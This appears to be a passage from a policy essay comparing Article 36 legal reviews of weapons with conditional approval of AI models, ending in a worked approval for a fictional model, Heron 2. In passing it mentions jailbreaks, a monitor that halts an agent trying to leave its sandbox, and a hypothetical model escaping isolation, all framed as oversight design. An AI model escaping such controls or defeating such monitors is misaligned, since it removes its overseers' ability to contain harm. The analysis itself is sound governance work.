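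| California's SB 53 | The developer's risk management and its published account of the model | Those in the developer's own framework | California's attorney general, through penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Britain | Mostly the use | Existing law in each field | Regulators within their own fields; none can block a model's release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model in the hands of chosen organisations | Defensive security work, under Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
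| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model with looser safeguards | Vetted users for direct access | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same model with extra safeguards | Open to the public; certain biology and cybersecurity tasks blocked | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The model with OpenAI's safeguards | Open to the public; cyber safeguards switched on | OpenAI |

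## How do weapons reviews limit approval to certain uses?

Some armed forces have been approving weapons for limited uses since the 1970s. A defence ministry mostly sets conditions for its own soldiers, who are under orders to follow them, whereas an AI company has to enforce its conditions on customers. Armed forces should therefore be among the easiest places to make conditional approval work.

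Most of these reviews follow Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the rules of war in the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the treaty studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare, which include supporting equipment and ways of fighting.

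The words "some or all" in Article 36 let reviewers restrict a weapon's use as well as accept or reject the weapon outright. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the article aims to keep out weapons that would be unlawful however an army used them, such as poison, and to restrict weapons that would be unlawful only in certain situations. Most weapons are of the second kind. For example, soldiers may lawfully fire a rifle at enemy soldiers but not at civilians, so the law restricts how they use rifles rather than banning them.

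### From specific bans to a verdict

Suppose an army wants to buy a rocket whose warhead destroys everything within 300 metres. This example is invented, but Lawand uses a similar one, a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, to show when reviewers should attach conditions to their approval.

The reviewers first look for specific bans in the treaties their state has joined and in customary law, which binds states because they have generally followed it as law. These rules prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect. None of these rules prohibits a large warhead, so the review continues.

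Reviewers then apply the general rules, which cover all weapons. A weapon must not cause suffering beyond what its military purpose justifies, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. An army must be able to aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Even then, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If no existing rule covers a weapon, Lawand wants reviewers to consider the principles of humanity and the public conscience. This fallback, known as the Martens clause, dates from an 1899 treaty.

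Reviewers can't apply the general rules without evidence about the rocket's design and performance. They need to know how accurate it is, how often it fails to explode, how large an area it covers, what wounds it causes, and whether doctors in the field could treat those wounds. Reviews therefore require doctors and engineers as well as lawyers. Lawand thinks reviewers should be able to demand more information and order tests.

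The number of people the rocket endangers depends on where it is used. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers about 0.28 square kilometres, which would contain about 2,800 people in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, but only one or two in farmland with five per square kilometre. If the rocket often lands 100 metres off target, people up to 400 metres from the target are also in danger.

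The reviewers then compare this evidence with the rocket's normal or expected use. Suppose the army plans to fire it at airfields and columns of vehicles in open country, and sometimes at headquarters in towns. Firing it in open country looks lawful, but the army would struggle to destroy a headquarters in a town without breaking the rules against indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks.

The reviewers can then approve the rocket without conditions, if they think it lawful for every use the army expects to make of it. They can also approve it on condition that nobody fires it into populated areas, require a modification such as a smaller warhead before they approve it, or reject it. Lawand argues that a state can hardly justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding, and that it should stop the purchase if the law prohibits the weapon.

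A modification to a weapon and a condition on its use can address the same danger, but the modification is likely to last longer. A rocket with a smaller warhead is less dangerous to a town no matter who fires it, including a later buyer. A rule against firing the original rocket at towns protects people only while its crews know and obey it. If the rocket would still be useful with a smaller warhead, the reviewers have a good reason to ask for one.

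### What counts as normal use

Lawand follows the ICRC's official commentary on the treaty in limiting the review to normal or expected use. A state doesn't have to foresee or analyse every possible misuse, because soldiers could use almost any weapon unlawfully. This limit is sensible because a strict general approval would require a weapon to be lawful even in its worst use, which would stop armies from buying even rifles.

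A weapon's expected use can still be worse than its official use. Lawand says a weapon's legality depends partly on how an army expects to use it on the battlefield, as well as on its design and intended purpose. Suppose an army's rocket crews often ignore a rule to keep a minimum distance from houses when under fire. Once the army knows this, it is hard to argue that firing too close is an unforeseeable misuse. The reviewers should take it into account as part of the rocket's expected use.

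But the guide doesn't tell reviewers to estimate how often soldiers will break a condition. Reviewers look closely at the risk inside the conditions (r_in in the earlier calculation) but may never consider the share of uses outside them (q). The EU's AI Act is stricter here because of its rule on foreseeable misuse.

Reviewers also can't settle in advance whether an attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target that day and how much the target matters. Usually only the commander on the spot can judge that. Lawand accepts this, but thinks reviewers should still deal with situations they can foresee. For example, the rocket's reviewers know how large the warhead is and that many people live in towns, even if they don't know which town the army will be fighting in.

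### Conditions in nine countries

Boulanin and Verbruggen's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017) describes in detail how nine countries conducted their weapons reviews, based on the authorities' answers to a questionnaire. SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.

The Netherlands relied on conditions the most. Its reviewers could approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it. They had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions. A working group investigated each weapon and drafted an opinion, a commission approved the opinion, and the minister of defence made the final decision, which bound all the armed forces.

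The compendium doesn't list the Dutch conditions, so some may be routine handling rules. Dutch reviewers also told a service early if its request was likely to fail, so that it could withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. Formal rejections would therefore undercount the weapons the reviewers kept out. Even so, the Dutch record is good evidence that conditional approval can be a review system's usual result.

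Belgium has the clearest example of a test that led to a condition of use. The Royal Military Academy studied non-lethal projectiles, such as rubber bullets, by firing them at stand-ins for the human body and simulating the impact on a computer. The reviewers used this work to recommend guidelines for users, including safety distances. Distance matters because a projectile slows down as it flies, and one that has lost half its speed hits with a quarter of the energy. A safety distance is also a practical condition, because instructors can teach it and soldiers can judge it roughly by eye.

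Eight of the nine countries described some way of limiting a weapon's use, although the limits had more force in some countries than in others. The British entry in this table also draws on the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016).

| Country | What reviewers could do about use | Force of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Attach conditions, as they nearly always did | Binding on all the armed forces once the minister had decided |
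| New Zealand | Attach limits on use | Binding, with no appeal |
| Germany | Supply a basis for rules on using the weapon | Binding unless overruled |
| Belgium | Recommend doctrine and training | Advisory, but usually followed |
| Norway | Identify conditions or restrictions on use | Advisory, but with significant weight |
| Sweden | Urge a limit on use or a change of design | Advisory |
| Britain | Record limitations on use | Formal legal advice |
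| United States | Advise on training, doctrine or rules of engagement | No purchase until the weapon met the legal requirements |

An American attorney reviewing a weapon generally could not impose conditions alone. The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, but its Department of Defense has required legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Its attorneys asked whether the weapon's intended use would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon was inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belonged to a prohibited class. If it passed, they also checked for legal restrictions specific to that type of weapon, such as the rules on mines. Whether a weapon was lawful did not generally depend on questions about targeting.

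An American review of the invented rocket might therefore find it lawful and leave other officials and commanders to decide whether it can be used in towns. This way, lawyers don't rule out an attack before anyone knows the facts. A headquarters on the edge of a deserted town, for example, might be a lawful target. But a commander may have only minutes to decide, without the test data that the reviewers had for months. A condition such as "no use in populated areas without approval from a senior commander" would deal with both problems fairly well, if someone has the authority to issue it.

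Germany's reviewers asked whether a weapon had a wide enough range of useful and lawful purposes to be worth introducing. This is a good question to ask before attaching a long list of conditions to an approval. If an army could lawfully fire a rocket only at airfields, and its likely enemies had only two airfields, it would have an expensive weapon it could seldom use, and its crews would be under pressure to break the conditions.

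### How a condition reaches the soldier

A condition in a legal opinion has no effect until it becomes an order or part of a soldier's training. Lawand wants armies to put conditions into their rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when and how they may use force, or into the weapon's standard operating procedures. The Dutch used operating instructions or directives from the chief of defence. Belgian reviewers recommended written doctrine, which is the army's official teaching on how to fight, along with proper training.

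For the rocket, the reviewers might write that crews must not fire it within a kilometre of inhabited buildings. The minister accepts this and the chief of defence issues a directive. Staff officers add the distance to the operating manual, and instructors train crews to measure it on a map. When a commander later asks for a strike near a village, a military lawyer can cite the rule. Article 82 of the same treaty requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders.

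The condition can get lost at any of these steps. The manual might go to print before the directive arrives, or the crew might use an old map that omits a new housing estate. The risk is particularly high with urgent purchases. The UK Ministry of Defence says that when troops need a weapon quickly, its lawyers may give their review orally and send fuller advice later. An oral review is better than none, but people have to remember the conditions until the written advice arrives.

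Despite these risks, an army is well placed to set and enforce conditions on how a weapon is used. It trains and commands the people who use the weapon, and it can punish them for disobedience or take the weapon away. Reviewers can also talk to the officers who write the manual. British reviewers send each draft of their review to the team buying the weapon to check their own understanding of the technology, and a second military lawyer has to sign the final version.

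### When reviewers have to start again

An approval under Article 36 covers a particular weapon and a particular way of using it, so a change to either can require a new review. Lawand says that states should repeat the review if they modify a weapon in a way that changes its function, or if they join a treaty that may affect its legality. They should also repeat it if new evidence about the weapon's performance or effects emerges, even after they have bought the weapon.

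The UK Ministry of Defence goes slightly further and reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. It may also review a new use of old equipment. Items that need a review include sights, data links and software that processes information about targets. A new radio may fall outside Article 36, but the lawyers still record their decision not to review it and consider whether it affects the performance of other equipment that might need a new review.

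In an account published by the ICRC, Lieutenant Van Hoofstat explains that the Belgian armed forces review weapons already in their arsenal if a modification alters their function. Adding an accessory can be enough to require a new review. If the army in the example fitted its rocket with a new guidance unit that doubled its range, crews could fire it at targets much further away, where they might know less about who was living nearby. The original tests would no longer be enough, even though the warhead was the same.

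Some reviews must be repeated after a certain period. A Dutch opinion could require this, and the Dutch commission extensively modified one of its opinions in 2015 after reconsidering it. A time limit is useful because other triggers for a new review depend on somebody noticing a change and reporting it. Soldiers who have found a convenient new use for a weapon may not think to tell a lawyer about it.

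Reviews also take place before the army has the finished weapon. Britain reviews equipment when it commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished equipment enters service. The early reviews can save a lot of money, since an army that discovers a legal problem after ten years of development may have to abandon or redesign the weapon. The final review is necessary because the finished weapon may differ from the plans.

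### A buyer can't rely on the seller's approval

When a state buys a weapon, it has to do its own review before signing the contract. Lawand writes that the state can't simply rely on the view of the manufacturer or seller, or on another state's evaluation. It should also get all the relevant information from the seller before the purchase. The same applies to weapons already on the market, and to old weapons that the state is buying for the first time.

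The UK Ministry of Defence follows this rule even for equipment that another country's armed forces already use, because states have different legal obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently. For example, in 2017 American policy treated cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, as legitimate weapons, but New Zealand had joined the treaty that bans them. New Zealand could not have relied on an American finding that a cluster bomb was lawful, however carefully the Americans had tested it.

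Two states with identical obligations might also use a weapon differently. A large country might buy the rocket to defend a desert border, while a small, crowded one might expect to fire it close to its own suburbs. The warhead is the same, but the second country can't assume that the first's approval covers its own plans.

Even within the American armed forces, one service can't rely on another's review. If the navy buys a weapon that the army has already reviewed, it still needs its own review, although Department of Defense attorneys often share their reviews and ask lawyers elsewhere in the department whether they agree.

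States buying weapons can reuse other states' evidence more freely than their legal conclusions. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Belgium could use other states' test results, and that New Zealand considered how other states had used a weapon and whether they had found it lawful. Reusing test results saves a small country from repeating expensive tests. The Dutch went further and could accept a foreign government's assessment as an assurance if that government was willing to substantiate it or if they had good experience with its reviews. They never treated a private manufacturer's assurance as sufficient.

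The Dutch approach comes close to what Lawand warns against. A well-documented foreign review is useful evidence, so the approach is defensible as long as the commission still reaches its own conclusion. It would be much less defensible if the commission accepted the foreign conclusion without checking whether Dutch forces planned to use the weapon in the same way.

A buyer may also have trouble getting the evidence. According to the compendium, records of American reviews are classified because they contain secret and commercially sensitive information. The United States can share some information from the review when it exports a weapon, so the buyer might learn that the Americans approved the weapon without learning everything they advised about its use.

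The seller's conditions don't bind the buyer's soldiers either. If the seller's rules of engagement forbid firing the rocket near houses, only the seller's own crews have to follow them. A seller can try to restrict the buyer through an export licence, but the weapons review only binds the state that conducts it. After the sale, people living near the buyer's targets depend on the buyer's own review for protection, if it conducts one.

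### How many states do this?

As far as anyone outside government can tell, countries often don't review new weapons at all. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia-Pacific region. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, still relies on this count, while noting that more than 170 states have joined the treaty whose Article 36 requires these reviews. Fewer than one in eight of those states are therefore known to conduct them.

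The true number could be higher, because a state may review its weapons without telling anyone. In 2006, Lawand knew of only six states that had shared the documents setting up their review procedures. France and Britain said they conducted reviews under internal instructions but had not made those instructions available. Britain has since published a description of its process, so some of the apparent growth may reflect greater openness rather than more reviews. Buchan still thinks many parties to the treaty probably do not meet their obligation, which seems likely given how few can point to any procedure.

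Another gap is that the treaty does not bind states outside it. Of these, only Israel and the United States are known to conduct reviews. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even though it is not a party to the treaty. Israel praises reviews without saying that they are obligatory. The ICRC's view is that states' general duty to ensure respect for the laws of war also requires them to conduct reviews. Buchan agrees that this duty requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but points out that it is narrower than Article 36, which also covers the earlier stages of study and development and applies every relevant rule of international law.

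Governments discuss their review methods with each other. Fourteen states took part in a British forum in 2015, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series, where government experts described their national practices. Such meetings help states that want to improve their reviews, but they don't show how many other states have started reviewing weapons.

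### Why outsiders can't check the results

States seldom publish the results of their weapons reviews. Lawand explains that they have no obligation to publish their findings or share them with other states, although parties to the treaty should tell each other about their review procedures. In 2017, Belgium and the Netherlands allowed access to their records only on a need-to-know basis, while in Sweden and New Zealand the public could request at least some official documents.

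It is sometimes unclear even how secret the reviews are. Lawand's guide, citing a 2001 presentation by W. Hays Parks, an army lawyer, says that most American reviews were unclassified and available to the public on request. The 2017 compendium says the records are classified. American practice may have changed in between, or the two accounts may describe different documents.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a review may describe a weapon's range, how often it fails and when soldiers are not allowed to fire it, which an enemy could use. If an enemy learned that crews could not fire the rocket within a kilometre of inhabited buildings, it could park its vehicles next to a block of flats. But the secrecy also protects careless reviews from criticism.

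Without access to the review's conditions, outsiders also can't estimate how often soldiers break them. Suppose one of these rockets hits a market. A journalist can count the dead and identify the rocket from its fragments, but without the review she can't tell whether the reviewers failed to foresee an attack in a town, whether they set a condition that never reached the crew, or whether the commander ignored it. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

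A related weakness is that most of the evidence about national practice comes from the governments themselves. Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium carefully summarizes what officials said about their own procedures. It is good evidence that the Dutch attach conditions to most weapons, since the officials who answered would know. But it contains no evidence about whether Dutch soldiers follow those conditions or whether civilians are safer as a result.

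Each state reviews its own weapons, though an international body could have provided a check. Some states proposed a special mechanism to assess new weapons during the negotiation of Additional Protocol I, but the idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). A state's military lawyers may be quite independent of the team that wants to buy a weapon. Britain's, for example, are independent of the army, navy and air force chains of command. But the lawyers still work for the same ministry as the team.

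The ICRC's guide, published in 2006, is also getting old. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that the ICRC was working on an update, and The Strategist reported in 2019 that one was on the way. The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (September 2024) said only that the ICRC had decided to begin a project to update the guide, partly to reflect current practice and the difficulties of reviewing new technologies, including AI-enabled weapons. No new edition appears to have come out by December 2026, so states that want to set up a review still have to start from the 2006 guide.

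## Can weapons review methods be used for AI models?

Weapons reviewers already have to deal with AI. Buchan divides military AI into systems that make decisions and systems that help people make them. The first group includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Buchan counts Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming missile to shooting it down.

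Decision-support software is harder to classify. Buchan counts it as a "means" of warfare under Article 36 if it directly affects a force's ability to attack, so software needs a review if it collects and processes information that an army uses in targeting. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate doesn't need one. He applies this test to three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, Gospel picks out buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human officers make the final decisions, but Buchan concludes that all three need a review because they help the officers find targets.

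This test depends on what an army does with the software, so it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If an army buys Heron 2 to plan canteen menus, nobody has to review it. If an intelligence officer later gives it drone photographs and asks which buildings look like command posts, it becomes a means of warfare, although the army has bought nothing new. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) argues that armies should review civilian software when they acquire it for use in conflict, but a check at the time of purchase would miss this later use. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) would at least make someone responsible for noticing the change, because it covers all AI that the department and the armed forces use, including frontier models, and requires an identifiable official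 to answer for each capability.

### Four difficulties and three conditions

Buchan gives four reasons why AI is hard to review. Developers often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". A system trained on incomplete, artificial or biased data may act unpredictably in a new place. If it keeps learning after the tests, it may start doing things nobody tested. An enemy can also tamper with the software or deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

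Luck probably doesn't explain a system's success in thousands of independent trials, but nobody knows what the system was relying on. If every tank in the test photographs stood on sand and every bus on tarmac, the system might have learned to recognise sand instead of tanks. It would have a perfect test record and could still attack a bus parked on sand.

Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who have to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, use only in stable and predictable settings, or direct human control at all times. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may conclude that the army can't lawfully use the system at all.

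Armies already use autonomous weapons under roughly these limits. According to the ICRC (2026), they aim them at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The ICRC also warns that the limits on locations and targets are getting looser.

Tests can make a condition such as "stable settings" more exact. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagine a drone that can identify a military target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. Reviewers would restrict the drone to those ranges. But smoke drifts, so the drone or an operator would have to monitor visibility. Buchan describes a similar case, an armed vehicle that can tell soldiers from civilians at low speed on stable ground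 in good weather, but is much less accurate at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He would give its commander a checklist.

Direct human control also needs testing, because an officer with a long list of suggested targets might accept bad advice as often as the Kenyan clinicians did. For attacks using Where's Daddy?, Buchan would require more than human approval. Because the system finds people at home, commanders would have to estimate the harm to civilians carefully before each attack and consider waiting or using a less destructive weapon. An investigator could later check whether a commander had made that estimate, but would find it much harder to check whether a human had been "in control".

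### When does an update need a new review?

All these conditions depend on tests of a particular version, and AI systems change often. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) point out that companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and update or retrain it while armed forces are using it. They ask when a modified system is new enough to need another review.

Buchan argues that a military AI system needs a new review only after a material change. If an army modifies software that defends its own network so that it can pursue attackers onto theirs, the software needs a new review. If engineers make an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, it doesn't need one, because it still does the same things. Buchan bases this on the wording of Article 36, which applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and he rejects the view that AI needs continuous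 review throughout its life.

Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews sets out the view Buchan rejects. In a passage he quotes, the guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception through purchase and into service. He says three specialists in weapons law, Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, hold a similar view.

Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes the revised guide in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The guide keeps the traditional steps and adds a "functional review" for new technology. Reviewers identify each targeting job that the software does, the legal rules for that job and the standard the software must meet. Testers then try the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, which may show that it can do a job lawfully in one situation but not in another. Copeland also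 describes how reviews can continue through a system's life, with lawyers advising the designers at the start, deciding whether the system is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and monitoring it afterwards.

The main reason to keep reviewing an autonomous weapon is that it does part of the soldier's job. Sanders and Copeland explain that reviewers of an ordinary machine gun presume the gunner will obey the law, so they leave out most of the rules on choosing targets. If software chooses the targets, reviewers have to check those rules as well. The software may also later receive data unlike its test data, or change its methods by learning. Goussac and Liivoja add that states' general duty to ensure respect for the laws of war is a more natural basis than Article 36 for checking systems that change, because it covers more than new weapons and continues after an army starts using a system.

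The main practical reason for Buchan's narrower rule is speed. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two American military lawyers, McKee and Colclough, discuss an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The other side might need to retrain its software within hours. Under US Army rules, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think that office can't keep up. They propose, among other things, that the basic system be reviewed centrally and that lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. They also want the army to define "substantial change" more strictly.

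Delay can harm civilians as well as soldiers. If an update stops a weapon from mistaking ambulances for troop carriers, the army must either do without the weapon or use the old version for as long as legal review lasts.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Sanders and Copeland would let lawyers in the field assess small changes, and would send only bigger ones, such as adding machine learning, to a higher level of government. An Australian Department of Defence instruction requires a review of "new or materially modified" weapons, which is close to Buchan's rule. Buchan wants a case-by-case assessment of whether a change is material, so someone has to look at the change before deciding that it needs no review. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether reviewers should look for material changes or wait until someone reports one.

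### New weights, then new tools

Suppose an army has approved Heron 2, version 2.0, for sorting drone photographs. The model marks vehicles that look military, and an analyst checks each one. In tests on 2,000 photographs of civilian vehicles, it wrongly marked 20 as military.

The developer then replaces the weights with version 2.1, which it describes as faster. This resembles Buchan's lighter drone in that the model's job hasn't changed, but new weights can affect anything the model does, and the developer's description may leave out the change that matters. Suppose testers run the same photographs again and version 2.1 also makes 20 mistakes. Version 2.0 mostly misread blurred tractors, but 12 of the new mistakes are ambulances. That change seems material on any sensible reading, since ambulances have special protection in war. The army would have missed this change if it had relied on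 the release notes or compared only the totals.

A full legal review of every version isn't practical either. If the developer released a new version every two weeks and each review took three months, reviewing one year's releases would take six and a half years. The army could instead rerun its tests automatically whenever the weights change, and have lawyers review the new version if the number or kind of mistakes falls outside limits set in advance. It also needs a contract that prevents the developer from replacing version 2.0 before those tests are finished.

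Next, the army keeps version 2.1 but gives it a tool that sends the position of each marked vehicle directly to an armed drone. The weights and test scores haven't changed, but a mistake that once wasted an analyst's time could now kill an ambulance crew. Buchan's rule works well here because the system has gone from advising to acting, like the software in his example that starts pursuing attackers. The Australian approach would lead to the same review, perhaps earlier if the lawyers heard about the tool while engineers were still designing it.

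Buchan's rule therefore works better for tools than for weights. People can usually tell from a new tool's description whether it changes what a system does, but they have to test new weights to find out. An approval for an AI model needs to require both a routine test after every change of weights and a fresh review whenever a new tool lets the model do something it couldn't do before.

### What is the normal use of a general-purpose model?

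A weapons reviewer learns a weapon's normal or expected use from the army that plans to use it. Sanders and Copeland suggest a matrix that sets each legal rule against the conditions in which the weapon will operate, such as light, distance and terrain. This is feasible for a weapon with a few uses. Ten rules, five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather make 200 cells, and testers can run some trials for each. For a chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject, nobody could list all the conditions the matrix would need.

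The developer's statement of purpose is poor evidence of how a model will be used, because the developer can write the statement as narrowly as it likes. Records of what people actually do with the model are better. OpenAI's simulations with past ChatGPT conversations show that a developer can use such records to make rough forecasts before release. But records from an old model won't include things that only the new one can do, and those may be the most dangerous.

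The number of users also affects what "expected" should mean. If one user in a million will try to shut down a hospital's computers with Heron 2, that use is very unusual, but with 50 million users the developer should expect about 50 people to try it. It seems reasonable to judge a model by its common uses when the harms are ordinary, but for severe harms an approver should count any use that is likely to happen at all, however small its share of all uses.

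Even with a complete list of uses, reviewers would need a standard to judge them against. Goussac and Liivoja stress that a weapons review applies existing law and can't settle what the law should forbid. Weapons reviewers can apply treaties on poison and blinding lasers. If a reviewer finds that Heron 2 makes a novice somewhat better at breaking into computers, there is no comparable rule for how much improvement is too much. Companies such as OpenAI set their own thresholds instead. A government that copied the weapons review without setting a standard would give its reviewers little basis for their decisions.

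### Why misuse matters more for a model

Weapons reviews leave out possible misuse, and for a rifle this is tolerable. Suppose an army gives a new rifle to 50,000 soldiers, and one in every 10,000 uses it to murder a civilian. Those five soldiers could have committed the murders with their old rifles, so approving the new rifle probably added very few deaths. Each murderer also needs to be near the victim, and the army knows who has which rifle.

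A model can give people an ability they didn't have before. Suppose each of the 50 people who want to shut down a hospital's computers has a 1% chance of success alone and a 10% chance with Heron 2. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 5, and most of them would not have happened without the approval. The attackers can work from another country, and if one of them finds a jailbreak and posts it online, the other 49 can use it the same day.

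These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If Heron 2 raised the chance of success only from 1% to 1.1%, it would be more like the new rifle. Most misuse of chatbots, such as cheating on homework, either does limited harm or was already almost as easy without them. An approver can leave much of it to schools and the police. The weapons method needs changing for the few severe harms that a model makes much easier.

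*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* says states must take greater care with AI systems that learn, because learning can have unpredictable results. That guards against a system that surprises its user. It doesn't address a criminal who asks Heron 2 for an attack and gets one, because the system has done what its user expected.

Buchan's point about enemy tampering is more useful. An enemy who disguises a school bus is trying to make the weapon go wrong, and reviewers can't dismiss this as misuse by someone else, because armies expect to face enemies. A jailbreak is similar, except that the attacker is one of the model's users. Reviewers who already ask how an enemy might deceive a weapon could also ask how a user might deceive a model, and require the same kind of tests.

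### When nobody commands the users

A weapons review can leave a lot undecided because other checks follow it. The US government describes at least two stages of review in a statement reproduced in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Lawyers first examine whether the law of war forbids a new weapon outright, and then always review particular operations in which soldiers use it. Australia likewise says its forces use their capabilities under orders, directives and approved targeting procedures, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

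Buchan's checklist works because a commander has a duty to read it and may be prosecuted for ignoring the law. Members of the public have no commander, and no lawyer reviews their plans before they use a chatbot. If the developer of Heron 2 showed the same checklist to 50 million people, most would click past it, and those with bad intentions would learn what the developer was worried about.

When the public uses a model, the developer has to rely on conditions it can enforce itself, by leaving out a tool, filtering requests, checking identities or closing accounts.

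Businesses and public bodies are in between. A hospital or a water company lacks military discipline, but it can train its staff, give them written instructions and dismiss those who disobey. It also knows who they are and can see what they do at work. The weapons method suits such customers best, and its three strict conditions carry over fairly well. Defensive use could mean examining only the company's own software, a stable setting could mean an isolated copy of that software, and human control could mean having an engineer approve every repair.

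### A worked approval for Heron 2

Suppose tests with the safeguards off have shown that Heron 2 can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. That rules out general approval. A regional water company wants to use the model to find and repair flaws in its billing software before criminals find them. The approver, an independent body that can grant, suspend and withdraw approvals, is imaginary, and all the test results below are invented.

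| Part of the approval | Terms | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Heron 2, version 2.0, in the developer's coding agent, on the developer's servers, with its present instructions, filter and monitor. Tools for reading code, running tests and drafting repairs | The developer keeps this version running and gives 30 days' notice before replacing any part |
| Permitted users | Twelve named security engineers | The company's head of security confirms the list every month; the developer checks identities and suspends anyone she hasn't confirmed |
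| Permitted tasks | Finding flaws in the company's billing software and drafting repairs | The company proves that it owns the code or may test it; the developer loads only that code |
| Excluded uses | Examining other organisations' systems; connecting to pumps or treatment equipment; taking working attacks out of the test environment | The developer blocks outside connections and exports; the company disciplines staff who try to get round the blocks |
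| Required safeguards | An isolated copy of the software; a monitor that stops the agent if it tries to leave; an engineer's approval for every repair; a year of records | The developer runs the isolated copy and the monitor; the engineers check repairs; both organisations keep records |
| Tests relied on | 3,000 independent sessions without an unauthorised action; two weeks of attempts by outside testers to defeat the filter and the isolation, all unsuccessful; a trial in which engineers caught 96 of 100 planted bad repairs | The approver chooses the outside testers and reads their full results; the company repeats the trial of its engineers every three months |
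| Events that reopen the approval | New weights, instructions or filter; a new tool; a new group of users; a successful jailbreak or escape; engineers catching fewer than 90 of 100 planted bad repairs; new evidence of harm elsewhere; the passing of 12 months | Whoever learns of the event reports it within a day; the developer suspends access after a jailbreak or escape; the approver decides whether to restore, change or end the approval |

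The last row includes new evidence of harm as a trigger for another review, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016) suggests for weapons. If Heron 2 escaped from an isolated environment at a bank, its approval for the water company would need another review, even if nothing had gone wrong at the water company.

Like the Australian policy, the last column makes particular people answerable. The policy requires an Accountable Officer to document and accept a system's risks, limitations and controls, and to pass them on before another officer takes over. So before the water company's head of security leaves, she should go through the table with her successor, including the list of engineers and the date of the next trial.

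Suppose in March the developer wants to move its customers to version 2.1. It keeps version 2.0 running for the water company and repeats the tests. The new version drafts no more bad repairs than the old one, but two of its bad repairs disable a password check, a kind of mistake version 2.0 never made. The approver asks the developer to fix this before the company switches.

In June the engineers ask for a tool that lets Heron 2 install its own repairs on the live billing system. They point out that the model has worked well for months, but it worked in an isolated copy, where a bad repair couldn't cut off anyone's account, and the engineers checked each repair before installing it. After tests on a copy that includes the live system's connections, the approver could allow the tool for repairs that an engineer has already signed off. It should refuse to let Heron 2 install unchecked repairs,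 because the approval depends on engineers catching the model's mistakes.

In September one of the 12 engineers takes a job elsewhere, and nobody closes his account. The filter won't stop him from looking for flaws in the billing software, because the approval allows that. At the end of the month the head of security leaves him off her list, and the developer suspends the account. Until then he can log in and read about flaws that his former colleagues haven't repaired. The company would do better to report departures on the day they happen.

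## Do end-use conditions on arms hold after transfer?

The developer of Heron 2 can enforce much of the water company's approval because the model stays on the developer's servers. A state that sells missiles, however, has to hand them over. Its weapons review doesn't bind the buyer's soldiers, so the state attaches end-use conditions, which limit who may hold or use the arms and for what. The buyer accepts these before delivery, and the seller then has to find out whether the buyer is keeping to them.

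### What the buyer agrees to

Suppose an American ally wants 500 night-vision devices for its border guards. It can buy them from the US government or from an American company, which needs an export licence (permission to ship the goods) from the State Department. More is known about government sales, largely because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits them for Congress. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) explains what buyers promise and what officials do when a buyer seems to have broken a promise.

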